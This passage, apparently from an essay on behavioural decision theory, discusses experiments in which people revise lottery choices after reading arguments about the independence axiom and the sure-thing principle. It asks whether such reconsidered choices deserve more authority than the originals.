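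The wording of an argument may matter as much as its content. Savage's table makes it easy to see that tickets 12 to 100 are the same within each pair, but hard to see that only gamble 1 is certain. One remedy is to present the best case for each side. Kruse found that people who read only the argument against their choice were as likely to switch as people who read both arguments. If people had just been following the researchers' advice, those who read only one argument should have switched more.

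Herweg and colleagues tested the effect of the layout by showing some people the lotteries in a grid and others the same information as a list. They found no significant difference in how often people violated the axioms or endorsed them at the end. Several of the experiments also randomized the order of questions so that the average result wouldn't depend on one particular sequence. But randomizing doesn't show whether a given person would have decided differently after hearing the arguments in another order, which is the problem Cailloux raised about the teacher who can't unhear an argument.

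### Whether the second choice deserves more authority

Nielsen and Rehbeck give the revised choice more weight because people make it with more information, after seeing the axiom and how their choices conflict with it. Benjamin and colleagues similarly assume that a reconsidered choice is closer to what someone would want after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. This assumption is plausible for a student who first misjudged a two-stage risk and then worked out that it was the same as a one-stage risk.

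But anyone who always gives the second choice more authority has to accept it whichever way people switch. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 31 people who had followed the sure-thing principle gave it up after reading the case for Allais. On this view, they corrected an error by adopting the same preferences that Savage had given up as mistaken. A defender of the principle can say that a bad argument misled them, but is then judging the second choice by the quality of the argument rather than by the fact that they changed their minds.

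There is also some doubt about how much thought goes into a revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of whether they stop to question an answer that comes quickly to mind. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed their lottery choices 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. People with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. Changing the lottery choices also took less time than dropping the axiom, an average of 28 seconds compared with 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, and a quick answer may come from someone who is sure. But the figures don't suggest that more reflective people are keener to obey independence.

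A revised choice deserves more trust when the person can explain what they had overlooked, has heard the best case for the original choice, and would apply the same reasoning to a new pair of lotteries. A person who revises after one argument has not reached a deliberated judgment in Cailloux and Meinard's sense, because they might change back after hearing the next one. Even a stable revision shows only that someone accepts an axiom. We can still ask whether they have good reason to, as we can with the man who keeps believing that tails is due after six heads.

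Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that an adviser might make a client who wants to follow independence better off by giving her something she wouldn't have chosen herself. In their laboratory, though, people who had endorsed independence and then violated it changed their lottery choices in only 34% of conflicts. An adviser who corrected every such client without asking would often impose a choice the client would have rejected. Showing her the conflict and the case for each side takes a few minutes, and she may have a reason the adviser hasn't considered.
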